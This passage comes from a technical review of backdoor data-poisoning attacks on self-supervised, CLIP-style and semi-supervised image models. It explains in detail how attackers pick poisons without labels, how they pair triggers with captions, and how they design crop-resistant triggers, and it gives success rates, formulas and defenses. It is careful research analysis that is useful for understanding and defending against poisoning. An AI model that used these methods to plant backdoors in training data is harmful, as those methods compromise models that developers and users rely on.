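The simpler of the two methods sorts the collection into groups of similar pictures. An existing encoder turns each picture into a feature vector, and the K-means algorithm divides the vectors into *K* groups. It starts from *K* random centers, assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The attacker then treats a group as if it were a category.

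On CIFAR-10, the groups ranged from 2,000 to more than 10,000 pictures, while the real categories had about 4,500 each. Larger groups tended to be less pure, presumably because they combined several categories. The attacker therefore takes the smallest group that has enough pictures and draws the poisons from it at random.

The result depends on the random starting centers. Purity was usually far above the 10% expected from a random choice, but in some runs it was only about 20%. With *K* set to ten, the true number of categories, it averaged 82%, plus or minus 19 points. An attacker without labels can't measure purity, so can't directly tell a good run from a bad one. The main CIFAR-10 results for clustering come from a run with 86.9% purity, which Wang and colleagues describe as a good one.

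The attacker may not know the true number of categories either. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate, was highest at 11 groups for CIFAR-10, and 11 gave about the same purity as ten. But the score hardly differed between nine and 13 groups, and average purity dropped to 70% with 15 or 20 groups.

### Close together and far from the rest

Contrastive selection, the other method, has no random start. It looks for a picture with many very similar neighbors and a clear drop in similarity beyond them. If the attacker wants *M* poisons, the software gives every picture *x* the score

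$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^+\in P_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x'\in N_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x')$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the feature vector of picture *x*, *P*ₓ contains the *M* pictures most similar to *x*, and *N*ₓ contains the next *M*. The software finds the picture with the highest score and puts the trigger on the pictures in its *P*ₓ. A picture in a large group with no clear boundary scores low even if its neighbors are close, because the next *M* are almost as close.

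Given a trained encoder, choosing the poisons on one graphics card took 9.3 seconds by clustering and 10.2 seconds by contrastive selection. Xue and Lou's attacker would have to look through about half the collection to find as many pictures of one category by eye. But neither method can find a category the attacker chooses, and these times exclude training the encoder. An attacker can often download an encoder for popular collections, but might have to train one for microscope images, which the study didn't test.

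Contrastive selection also compares every picture with every other. That takes about 2 billion comparisons for CIFAR-10 and ten million times as many for the 142 million pictures in DINOv2's collection. The attacker would need a faster, approximate way to find neighbors at that size.

### Why a shared category should help

Wang and colleagues derive their score from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let *X* be a picture from the collection and let *S* be 1 if the attacker puts the trigger on it and 0 otherwise. Self-supervised training tries to keep as much information about *X* as possible. An encoder should therefore learn the trigger most easily, they argue, if *S* is closely related to what it learns anyway. Assuming that a good encoder keeps practically everything about a picture, they conclude that the attacker should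 maximize

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S)$$

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the picture, and *H*(*X*|*S*) is the uncertainty that remains after learning whether the picture carries the trigger. A set of Rottweilers seems to leave less uncertainty than a random mixture, so it should be the better choice of poisons.

Taken literally, the formula gives the same value for Rottweilers as for an equal number of random pictures. Mutual information is symmetric, so *I*(*X*;*S*) also equals *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*X*). If we know which picture we have, we can check the attacker's list to see whether it carries the trigger, so *H*(*S*|*X*) is zero. That leaves *H*(*S*), which depends only on the number of poisons. At a poison rate of 0.6%, it is 0.053 bits in both cases.

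The argument works better if the category *Y* replaces the whole picture, as in a remark by Wang and colleagues about attacks with labels. *I*(*Y*;*S*) measures how well a picture's category predicts whether it carries the trigger. With 100 equal categories and a poison rate of 0.6%, it is 0.043 bits if all the poisons come from one category, 0.020 bits if they come evenly from ten, and zero if they come evenly from all 100. It also shrinks, relative to its maximum, when the same poisons are a smaller share of a larger category. By this measure, the attacker wants high coverage as well as high purity.

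Li and colleagues' calculation offers a more direct reason to choose similar pictures. In it, each poison pulls the trigger's features *f*(*r*) towards those of the picture underneath. If the trigger has the same weight in every poison, the pulls add up to something proportional to

$$f(r)^{\top}\sum_{x\in P} f(x)$$

where *P* is the set of poisons. Feature vectors that point in similar directions add up to a long vector that points towards their category, while those from many categories partly cancel. The squared length of the sum equals the total similarity over all pairs of poisons. That total is also the first part of the criterion that Wang and colleagues simplified into their score. Like the original calculation, this one assumes that the features of picture and trigger blend linearly.

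### Purity and success on ImageNet-100

The table gives the results for SimCLR encoders trained on ImageNet-100. "Closeness alone" uses only the first sum in the score, and "separation alone" uses only the second. In the last two rows, the attacker has labels and takes every poison from the category that clustering or contrastive selection had hit. The trigger and the number of poisons are the same.

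| How the attacker chose the poisons | Purity | Attack success rate | Accuracy on pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7% | 1.2% | 58.5% |
| Closeness alone | 38.8% | 1.8% | 53.8% |
| Separation alone | 44.4% | 3.3% | 44.5% |
| Clustering | 94.3% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Contrastive selection | 99.7% | 74.5% | 19.3% |
| With labels, clustering's category | 100% | 53.5% | 30.4% |
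| With labels, contrastive selection's category | 100% | 75.0% | 18.6% |

Accuracy on clean pictures was about 62% every time.

Success rises with purity, from 3.3% at 44% purity to 40.3% at 94%, but there are no measurements in between, so the table doesn't show how well a set with 60% Rottweilers would work. The sets also differ in the categories they contain and in how compact they are, since contrastive selection deliberately picks a compact group.

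The category alone makes a large difference. The two sets chosen with labels are both perfectly pure, yet one succeeded 53.5% of the time and the other 75.0%. That gap of 21 points could account for most of the 34-point gap between clustering and contrastive selection. Contrastive selection may have picked a category that is easier to attack, although its score may also be good at finding such categories. The tables give only one success rate per test, with no measure of spread, so chance could also have contributed.

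A fairer way to judge the effect of purity is to compare each method with the labeled attack on the same category. About 40 of the poisons chosen by clustering came from other categories, and its success rate was 40.3%, compared with 53.5% for the labeled attack, which had no such poisons. Contrastive selection chose only about two poisons from other categories, and its success rate was half a percentage point below that of the labeled attack. But the labeled attacker also drew a new set of pictures from the category, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of purity.

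The accuracy column can mislead. Poisons chosen for separation alone reduced accuracy by 17 points, but no category received more than 3.3% of the pictures with the trigger.

### More mixtures on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has results for more levels of purity because Wang and colleagues also used encoders trained by other methods to choose poisons for that dataset. The table sorts all the sets by purity. The victim's encoder was always trained with SimCLR, regardless of which encoder was used to choose the poisons.

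| How the attacker chose the poisons | Purity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| Separation alone | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Contrastive selection, Barlow Twins encoder | 65.4% | 59.2% |
| Clustering, Barlow Twins encoder | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Clustering, SimCLR encoder | 86.9% | 98.8% |
| Contrastive selection, BYOL encoder | 88.2% | 97.2% |
| Contrastive selection, SimCLR encoder | 90.4% | 88.2% |
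| Clustering, MoCo v2 encoder | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Contrastive selection, MoCo v2 encoder | 95.4% | 86.5% |
| Clustering, BYOL encoder | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| Closeness alone | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| With labels, contrastive selection's category | 100% | 95.3% |
| With labels, clustering's category | 100% | 99.6% |

Here an attack can work even if a third of the poisons come from the wrong categories. The 2021 experiments did not show whether a set with 80% Rottweilers would work almost as well as a pure one. On CIFAR-10, at least, an attack using a set with 83% purity succeeded 84.8% of the time.

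Above that level, higher purity doesn't reliably help. The set with 86.9% purity did better than seven of the eight purer ones. Using labels to remove the roughly 350 pictures outside its most common category raised the success rate by less than a percentage point. The sets also target different categories. Those with the same most common category shared up to 74% of their pictures, while those with different ones shared none.

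Choosing pictures by closeness alone produced the purest set without labels but the lowest success rate of any set above 80% purity, possibly because the poisons were too similar. If they all showed, say, red cars from the front, the trigger might become linked to that kind of picture and not to cars in general. Random pictures of cars would cover the category better, which might also explain part of the gain from 88.2% to 95.3% when the attacker used labels to choose pictures from contrastive selection's category.

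An attacker who can change labels can choose more varied poisons, because the pictures don't have to resemble each other. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a way to choose poisons for this kind of dirty-label attack so that they cover a wide range of features, again using an existing encoder.

High purity doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Dai and colleagues pasted a patch onto pictures of trucks only, at a poison rate of 1% of CIFAR-10, and got success rates from about 13% with MoCo v2 to 39% with BYOL. Their poisons covered about a tenth of the trucks, far less than in the table. The low success rates could be due to this low coverage, the category or the trigger. With SimCLR, both no-label methods still succeeded more than half the time at a poison rate of 2%, enough to cover about a fifth of a category.

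### What random poisons do

On ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, random poisons didn't steer pictures toward any single category. The most common category received only 1.2% of them. Saha and colleagues didn't report such a count for their 2021 random test, which used almost ten times as many random poisons, so the new result doesn't establish what happened in that test.

Random poisons had a larger effect on CIFAR-10. With SimCLR, accuracy was 86.9% on clean pictures and 68.5% on pictures with the trigger. Wang and colleagues don't report how a clean encoder performs on pictures with the trigger, so the patch itself could have caused part of the drop. But the patch is only three pixels by three, less than 1% of the picture. With the same poisons, the drop was 10 points for Barlow Twins, 8 for MoCo v2 and 5 for BYOL.

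The mistakes were also concentrated in one category. The classifier got 68.5% of the pictures right, so if its mistakes had been spread evenly over the ten categories, each would have attracted about 3.5% of the pictures from the other nine. One category attracted 14.9%, which is more than two fifths of all the mistakes. Wang and colleagues compare this success rate with the 10% expected from random guessing, which understates the concentration because the classifier was far more accurate than random guessing. With BYOL on ImageNet-100, one category attracted 6.5%, when an even spread would give about 0.5%.

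Random poisons may therefore have created a weak backdoor, but the evidence is limited without a clean encoder for comparison. Even if they did, the attacker couldn't have planned it, because the attack didn't hit the most common category among the poisons, whereas it did with every other method.

The results are similar with a different trigger, a faint image of Hello Kitty blended over the whole picture. Random poisons reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.5% to 47.7%, and 26.6% of the pictures went to one category. That share rose to 71.3% with clustering and 73.8% with contrastive selection. A trigger that covers the whole picture could also confuse a clean encoder, so testing it on one as a control matters even more here.

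A trigger can also make the features of different pictures more similar without moving the pictures into a category. Dai and colleagues saw this in the MoCo v2 encoder on which the truck attack had nearly failed. Adding the trigger to pictures from various categories raised the average cosine similarity of their features by 0.054, compared with about 0.023 for encoders trained on clean collections. The poisons all showed trucks, so we can't tell from this result whether a mixed set would have the same effect. If it did, that would explain how random poisons can lower accuracy without giving the attacker a target.

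### The attacker doesn't choose the category

Contrastive selection's 74.5% is as high as many of the targeted attacks reach, but its task is easier because the method picks the category. An attacker who wants pictures to pass as Rottweilers gains nothing if the method picks school buses. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as making the model fail on pictures with the trigger, and any category works for that purpose.

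The backdoor's target was the most common category among the poisons, so an attacker who recognizes the pictures can at least identify it by looking at a few before releasing them. With microscope images, the attacker might see only similar shapes and not know what a biologist would call them.

An attacker who recognizes the pictures could also choose a target. From the many groups K-means produces, the attacker could pick the one with Rottweilers instead of the smallest suitable one. Or the attacker could put the trigger on the *M* nearest neighbors of a single Rottweiler photograph in the collection. This would produce hundreds of poisons from one reference image, and the attacker would need to alter the collection but not control the training. Wang and colleagues tested neither idea. Purity would probably be lower than in their tests, where the score could be used to select the most clearly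 separated group in the whole collection.

Category size also matters, because no method can find 700 pictures of one category if the largest has only 300. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 have categories of nearly equal size, all larger than the set of poisons. In a web collection, the attacker would have to guess how many pictures a group can supply. In DINOv2's collection, the purest group large enough for a 0.5% poison rate might be "dogs" or "buildings" rather than a single breed or style.

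A later user may also sort pictures into categories that the collection never had. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the encoder on ImageNet-100 and the classifier on CIFAR-10, and measured only accuracy. The trigger reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 45.8% after contrastive selection, their own attack, and from 69.5% to 47.8% after the attack with labels. They point out that their attack left the lower accuracy, but the drops were practically equal, at 22.2 and 21.7 points.

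### Other training methods

The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer will train the encoder. Wang and colleagues chose the poisons once, with a SimCLR encoder, and trained new encoders on the same poisoned collection by several methods. Barlow Twins pulls two views together while discouraging the numbers in a feature vector from carrying the same information. DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2 and DINOv3, trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. MoCo v3 is a later version of MoCo v2. The table gives the attack success rates.

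| Training method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, contrastive | ImageNet-100, random | ImageNet-100, clustering | ImageNet-100, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 98.8% | 88.2% | 1.2% | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 9.0% | 44.0% | 62.1% | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% |
| BYOL | 6.1% | 47.9% | 41.4% | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 12.2% | 19.7% | 44.3% | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% |
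| DINO | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 21.4% | 55.0% |
| MoCo v3 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 36.8% | 69.8% |

On ImageNet-100, contrastive selection succeeded at least half the time with all six training methods and always did better than clustering. On CIFAR-10, clustering did better with SimCLR and BYOL. The poisons were identical in each column, so the training method alone can change the success rate of one set from 19.7% to 98.8%. There is therefore probably no single purity threshold for a working backdoor.

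### Fine-tuning and screening

Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network on labeled pictures instead of freezing the encoder, weakens the backdoor. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SimCLR encoders on the labeled tenth of each collection. On ImageNet-100, the success rate fell from 74.5% to 24.6% for contrastive selection and from 40.3% to 4.2% for clustering. On CIFAR-10, it fell less, from 88.2% to 70.4% for contrastive selection and from 98.8% to 83.2% for clustering.

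After fine-tuning on ImageNet-100, the encoder poisoned through contrastive selection was still 15 points less accurate on pictures with the trigger than on clean ones. For the attack that used labels, the gap was 13 points and the success rate was 19.5%, so choosing the poisons without labels didn't make the backdoor easier to remove.

PatchSearch, which screens a collection for trigger-like patches, worked much better. It reduced the success rate on ImageNet-100 to 2.4% for both no-label methods and 1.7% for the attack with labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacks resist PatchSearch better, but a difference of 0.7 points without repeated runs is weak evidence for that. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 61%, so screening reduced it only slightly.

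### Little follow-up since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the purity tests. Dai and colleagues compared six poisoning attacks in 2026 but did not include this one. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* returns to the earlier assumption that the attacker has pictures of the target category.

The closest later experiment is by Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*. They attacked networks that sort unlabeled pictures into groups themselves, without a downstream classifier. Using ImageNet-10, which has 13,000 pictures in ten categories, they measured how often a picture ended up in the group that matched its category. With poisons from one category, this accuracy was 89.3% on clean pictures and 80.5% on pictures with the trigger. With poisons from several categories, it fell further, from 88.4% to 73.3%.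 They also ran the control that was missing in 2024 by testing a clean network on pictures with the triggers pasted on, which reduced its accuracy only from 89.5% to 89.0%.

Poisons from several categories did more damage in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which seems to contradict the results for random poisons, but they gave each category its own trigger. They had therefore planted several separate backdoors, each tied to only one kind of picture. At test time, they added a trigger from a different category to each picture. They used the true categories to set this up, although the attacker they describe has no labels.

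The extra damage may not come from the number of categories. In another test, Zhou and colleagues poisoned a single category with three triggers in turn, and accuracy fell to 83.1%, 77.9% and 73.2%. The strongest trigger did as much damage as the attack on several categories.

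## Off-category images when training uses captions or a few labels

In image-only training, an attacker can link the trigger to the target category only through the picture itself. Captions or labels give the attacker another way to make that link. Image-text training pairs each picture with a caption, and semi-supervised training combines a few labeled pictures with many unlabeled ones. Off-category poisons work well with captions but mostly fail with a few labels.

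### A basketball caption on any picture

CLIP and similar models consist of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Training gives each picture features similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted the first backdoors in such models. They trained copies of CLIP on CC-3M, a set of about three million captioned web pictures.

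To make "basketball" the target, the attacker searches the collection for captions containing that word, attaches them to other pictures from the collection, and pastes a small checkerboard onto each picture. The procedure doesn't select pictures by category, so most of them presumably don't show basketball. For example, a picture of an egret would work as a poison if it had the checkerboard and a caption containing "basketball".

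With 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the collection, the attack hit one chosen category out of 1,000 50% of the time. Most image-only attacks poison 0.5%, which is 50 times as much. The checkerboard covers about half a percent of the picture. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall significantly.

The attack needs many different captions. Training can bring a picture of an egret and a caption about basketball together by moving the features of either one, and the attacker wants the picture's features to move. If every poison had the same caption, training could move that caption's features instead. With hundreds of captions, changing how the network encodes the checkerboard is easier than moving them all. A few bad captions, such as one about a hoop on a rural house, do little harm to the attack.

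The 50% comes from zero-shot classification, in which the software compares a picture's features with those of sentences such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest sentence. The image-only experiments used a linear classifier trained on labeled pictures. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work on a zero-shot classifier and fail on a linear one, but they did not establish why. Perhaps the poisons bring the trigger's features closer to those of sentences about basketball, which may differ slightly from the features of basketball photographs, and a linear classifier learns only from the photographs.

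### 300 poisons in collections of different sizes

Training enough models to measure success rates took about 10,000 hours of graphics-card time, so for their other tests Carlini and Terzis pasted the trigger onto unrelated pictures and checked how similar the features became. The features of two ordinary pictures typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding the trigger to both pictures raised it to 0.78 in a model trained with a poison rate of 0.01%.

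By this measure, 300 poisons worked about equally well in collections of 50,000 and three million pictures, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, the effect weakened only at two and three million pictures. This indirectly supports Saha and colleagues' untested suggestion that a few hundred poisons could be enough in a much larger collection. The support is only indirect because here the captions created the link. The measure also shows only that pictures with the trigger gather together in the feature space, not that they gather near the target.

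### Random pictures are still the standard poisons for CLIP

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), a defense paper, still describes the backdoor attacker as injecting random pictures with the trigger and captions that name the target. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) also describes a variant in which the attacker leaves the captions alone and adds the trigger to pictures whose captions already name the target. An attacker who has bought lapsed domains could combine the two by choosing image addresses whose captions contain "basketball" and serving unrelated pictures with the trigger there.

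### Guesses that become labels

Semi-supervised training may start with only ten labeled pictures per category. The model first trains on these, then predicts the categories of the unlabeled pictures and trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were real labels.

FixMatch, a common algorithm of this kind, makes a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each unlabeled picture. It takes the guess from the light copy and trains the model to give the same answer for the heavy one. For a batch of *B* unlabeled pictures, training minimizes

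$$L_u = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left[p_b(\hat y_b)\ge\tau\right]\,\log q_b(\hat y_b)$$

Here *ŷ*_b is the model's best guess for the light copy of picture *b*, *p*_b(*ŷ*_b) is the probability it gives that guess, and *q*_b(*ŷ*_b) is the probability it gives the same category for the heavy copy. The bracket is 1 when the model's confidence reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so training skips pictures the model is unsure about.

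The attacker can influence this formula only through the model's guess, called the pseudo-label. Suppose the target is "horse" and the attacker puts the trigger on a frog. If the model guesses "frog", it learns to label a frog with the trigger as a frog. With poisons from ten categories, the trigger appears with ten different pseudo-labels and helps to predict none of them, so training doesn't push the model to use it.

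### DeHiB's disguised frogs

Yan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DeHiB*, tried to force the model to guess the target category. Their attacker takes pictures from both the target category and others, adds an adversarial perturbation (a slight change to the pixels calculated to make a model see the wrong category), and then adds the trigger. If the perturbation works, the model guesses "horse" for a picture of a frog, and training links the trigger to horses.

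The attacker needs a model similar to the victim's to calculate the disguise. DeHiB trains one on the victim's own labeled pictures. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, considered this unrealistic because developers choose and guard those few pictures carefully. They tested DeHiB with the real labeled pictures and with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset.

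They also tested four attacks designed for fully labeled data. One puts a fixed trigger on off-category pictures, and they report that it failed completely but give no numbers. The other three use pictures of the target category. Clean-label BadNets adds small squares, while Label-Consistent and Narcissus add adversarial perturbations. The table gives the success rates for five training algorithms on CIFAR-10, with 100 poisoned pictures, or 0.2% of the training set.

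| Attack | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeHiB with the labeled pictures | 22.0% | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.8% | 16.9% |
| DeHiB without them | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Clean-label BadNets | 9.1% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Label-Consistent | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Narcissus | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that poisons must come from the target category doesn't follow from the table alone. The three attacks that took all their poisons from that category failed too, and DeHiB with the labeled pictures beat them on every algorithm despite using pictures from other categories. Success seems to depend on whether the model guesses the target category for a poison, which it sometimes does for a disguised frog.

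They attribute DeHiB's failure to cropping and color changes, which destroy the disguise. In one example, the model classified an airplane, a car and a bird as horses until the software cropped them, and then as a ship, a cat and a cat. This explains why DeHiB did poorly in general, but not why it did so much worse without the labeled pictures, since the software altered the poisons in the same ways in both tests. It probably did worse because a disguise calculated on one model doesn't work on another trained on different pictures. More labels didn't prevent the drop, since the success rate still fell from 22.0% to 1.0% with MixMatch, which used 4,000 labeled pictures instead of 100.

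Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, point out another weakness of DeHiB, which assumes that the developer trains a model on the labeled pictures before continuing with the unlabeled ones. Most current algorithms use both from the start, so they never produce a model trained only on labeled pictures, which is what the disguise is meant to fool.

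### The same trigger on ships and on everything else

Feng and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the table. They used DeNeB, an attack closely related to DeHiB, on CIFAR-10 with "ship" as the target and an 8-by-8-pixel square as the trigger. With poisons from different categories, success rates were 8.5%, 8.5% and 9.3% on three training algorithms. When they took the poisons only from ships and changed nothing else, the rates rose to 30.1%, 25.0% and 18.9%.

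This is good evidence that the category matters in semi-supervised training, though it covers only one target category. During training, the model gradually sorted the off-category poisons into their correct categories, as expected under the pseudo-label account. But using the right category isn't enough, since even the pure sets failed on at least about 70% of pictures.

The trigger may explain much of the remaining failure. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that heavily altering images often removes or covers a small square trigger. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks* still reports an average success rate as high as 96.9% for simple backdoors on FixMatch.

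### A hundred horses under a faint grid

Shejwalkar and colleagues designed an attack to avoid these failures. They cover pictures of the target category, such as horses, with a faint, repeating grid, so that any crop still contains part of the trigger. At first the model labels the horses correctly without using the grid. As training continues, it learns to use the grid because it is a simpler predictor of "horse" than the animal's shape.

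The table gives success rates at a poison rate of 0.2%, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where the poison rate was 0.1%. SVHN is a collection of photographed digits.

| Collection | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 84.3% | 81.5% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| SVHN | 83.7% | 51.1% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 50.1% |
| STL-10 | 86.2% | 82.2% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 49.8% |
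| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 97.1% | not tested | 91.8% | not tested |

The paper claims in one place that every result is above 80%, but only 14 of the 18 are. The results are still far above those of the earlier attacks.

The attack needs few pictures of the target category. On CIFAR-10, 100 poisons equal about 2% of the horse pictures. Shejwalkar and colleagues sometimes got slightly better results by repeating a smaller set of pictures to keep the total at 0.2%. With UDA on CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate from 81.5% to 84.3%, though the benefit depended on the number of copies.

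Adding more poisons can make the attack less effective, even when they all show the target category. In tests of rates from 0.1% to 0.5%, the attack worked best in the middle of the range. At the higher rates, the model gave some of the poisons wrong pseudo-labels, which again linked the trigger to several categories. The attack also tended to do worse on target categories the model often misclassified. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the model classified only 72% of birds and 65% of cats correctly, and both made poor targets.

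In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) present a defense that reduced the average success rate of such attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%. They blur the pictures to weaken the trigger and, early in training, teach the model which categories a picture does not belong to. Later they blend unlabeled pictures with labeled ones, which spreads any trigger over many categories. This blending deliberately creates the kind of mixture that ruins an attack, but the result doesn't show that mixing alone works, because the other two steps had already cut the success rate to about 1%. They added the blending mainly to recover accuracy on clean pictures.

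### What changes without captions or labels

Carlini and Terzis' poisons depend on their captions. If a developer trains on the same pictures without the captions, nothing links the egret to basketball, and it is one of 300 random pictures with a checkerboard. The same files could therefore plant a targeted backdoor in one developer's model and have almost no effect on another's.

An attacker has reason to avoid random mixtures of images in both semi-supervised and image-only training, but for slightly different reasons. A semi-supervised model can ignore a trigger that doesn't predict a category. In image-only contrastive training, the trigger can still help the encoder match two views of a poisoned image, whatever else the image shows, so the encoder may learn to recognize the trigger without linking it to any category.

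The rule that every poison must be a picture of the target category doesn't strictly apply to image-only encoders. Pseudo-labels sort pictures into distinct categories, so a picture that the model recognizes as a tiger can't help an attacker who wants "tabby cat". An image-only encoder has no list of categories, so a tiger picture might still lead it to associate the trigger with cats in general. CorruptEncoder also showed that a cut-out dog on an unrelated background can replace a whole photograph of a dog.

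The success with 2% of the horses may not carry over to image-only training either. Once the model has labeled the poisoned images "horse", they have the same label as every clean horse, so the number of clean horses matters less. Image-only training relies only on the similarity between pictures. Dai and colleagues' attack, which used about a tenth of CIFAR-10's trucks, had low success rates, though it also used a different trigger.

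Good triggers seem to transfer more easily between training methods. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* found that a frequency-based trigger designed for self-supervised learning was one of the two most successful triggers in semi-supervised training.

Some developers combine these kinds of training, as with the encoder in *Xray-Visual Models*. An off-category poisoned image whose caption names the target might have no effect in the image-only stage but create a backdoor in a later stage that uses captions. Nobody seems to have tested this.

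## When the attacker does not know the downstream categories

An attacker who poisons an image-only collection cannot control how a later user will sort pictures. Li and colleagues tested their attack, CTRL, when the user's categories differed from those in the training collection.

### A trigger in the colors of the whole picture

CTRL poisons up to 1% of the training collection, choosing all the pictures from one category. It separates each picture's color from its brightness and changes only the color, because people hardly notice small color changes. It breaks the color information into waves of different frequencies, strengthens a few of them and reassembles the picture. This leaves a faint ripple over the whole picture, so almost any crop contains some of it, which isn't true of a small patch. When Li and colleagues pasted the 2021 attack's patch into the same corner of every poisoned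 picture, that attack's success rate fell to about chance.

At a poison rate of 1%, CTRL succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 (depending on the training method), 42% to 84% on CIFAR-100, and 20% to 39% on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, making the ripple five times as strong at test time as in the poisoned images raised the success rate from 36% to 99%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The attack still succeeded 71.7% of the time when the user retrained the whole network, compared with 86.3% when the user retrained only the classifier.

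On CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, Li and colleagues got success rates of 12% with 50 poisons, 34% with 150, 59% with 250, 64% with 350 and 69% with 500. A CIFAR-100 category has only 500 training pictures, so the largest set of poisons is as big as a whole category. In CIFAR-10, 500 pictures are only a tenth of a category, but the success rate with the same training method was 85.3%. This suggests that the attack doesn't need high coverage, at least in collections of this size. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker has fewer wrong labels to avoid with ten categories than with 100.

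Other researchers got very different results from the same attack. The table gives its success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Li and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | *Noisy Alignment*, with blur | *Noisy Alignment*, without blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.3% | 97.9% | 22.0% | 81.1% |
| BYOL | 61.9% | about 66% | 13.4% | 67.9% |
| SimSiam | 74.9% | 93.2% | 13.4% | 68.5% |
| MoCo v2 | not tested | about 10% | 11.2% | 40.1% |

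Blurring explains much of the disagreement. Many contrastive recipes blur some of the views, which weakens a fine ripple, but Li and colleagues omitted this step. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* included blurring and found that CTRL nearly failed, even though the study apparently used five times as many poisoned images. On ImageNet-100, it reported a success rate of at most 4.7% for CTRL, and Dai and colleagues also found CTRL close to chance. Li and colleagues had shrunk the ImageNet-100 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, which may have made their test easier.

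### What the cross term does

In Li and colleagues' calculation, training raises the product of two blends of picture and trigger, with α as the trigger's weight. Suppose that both views have the same features, that the picture's and the trigger's feature vectors have length 1, and that *c* is the cosine similarity between the two. The product is then

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,c$$

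Only the last part, the cross term, involves both the picture and the trigger. With α at 1/2, the first two parts add to 0.5. If the trigger's features are unrelated to a truck's, *c* is 0 and the product is 0.5. If training turns the trigger's features towards the truck's until *c* is 0.8, the product rises to 0.9. With a faint trigger, at α = 0.1, the same change raises the product only from 0.82 to 0.96, so linking the trigger to the truck improves the training objective less.

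The example follows Li and colleagues in treating the product as a cosine similarity, but a cosine compares only the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. The cosine of two identical views is always 1, so moving the trigger towards the truck would not raise it in a real encoder. It does rise if the trigger is stronger in one view than in the other. With trigger weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the cosine rises from 0.47 to 0.92 as *c* goes from 0 to 0.8. Such differences are common in practice. For example, the software turned about one view in five gray, which removes a trigger made of color.

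Li and colleagues also measured the link directly by adding the trigger to 1,000 test pictures, finding the 100 clean views nearest to each in the feature space, and counting how many showed the target category. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, in line with the calculation. The success rate followed the same pattern with a delay.

In a network trained with labels, by contrast, the attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. The network gave pictures with the trigger the same label as pictures of the target category, but their features stayed apart. CTRL works without labels, so its success depends on where the encoder places pictures with the trigger in the feature space.

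### From one set of categories to another

To test transfer, Li and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then built classifiers for the other dataset or for GTSRB, which has 43 kinds of traffic sign. A CIFAR-10 classifier built on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-100 was 55.7% accurate on clean pictures and 20.5% accurate on pictures with the trigger.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show which wrong categories the classifier chose. If it had put 77% of the pictures with the trigger into one category and classified the rest as well as usual, its accuracy would have been 20.5%, but scattered errors could have produced the same figure. Li and colleagues also don't report how a clean encoder performs on pictures with the trigger in this test.

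Li and colleagues do describe one case in which the errors were concentrated in a few categories. The poisoned images showed trucks, and the downstream collection had no "truck" category. Pictures with the trigger tended to be classified as "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". These are CIFAR-100 categories and "truck" is a CIFAR-10 category, so the example must come from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, not from the test that produced the 20.5% figure. They give no counts, but the pattern resembles the spillover from Rottweilers to other dogs in the 2021 experiments.

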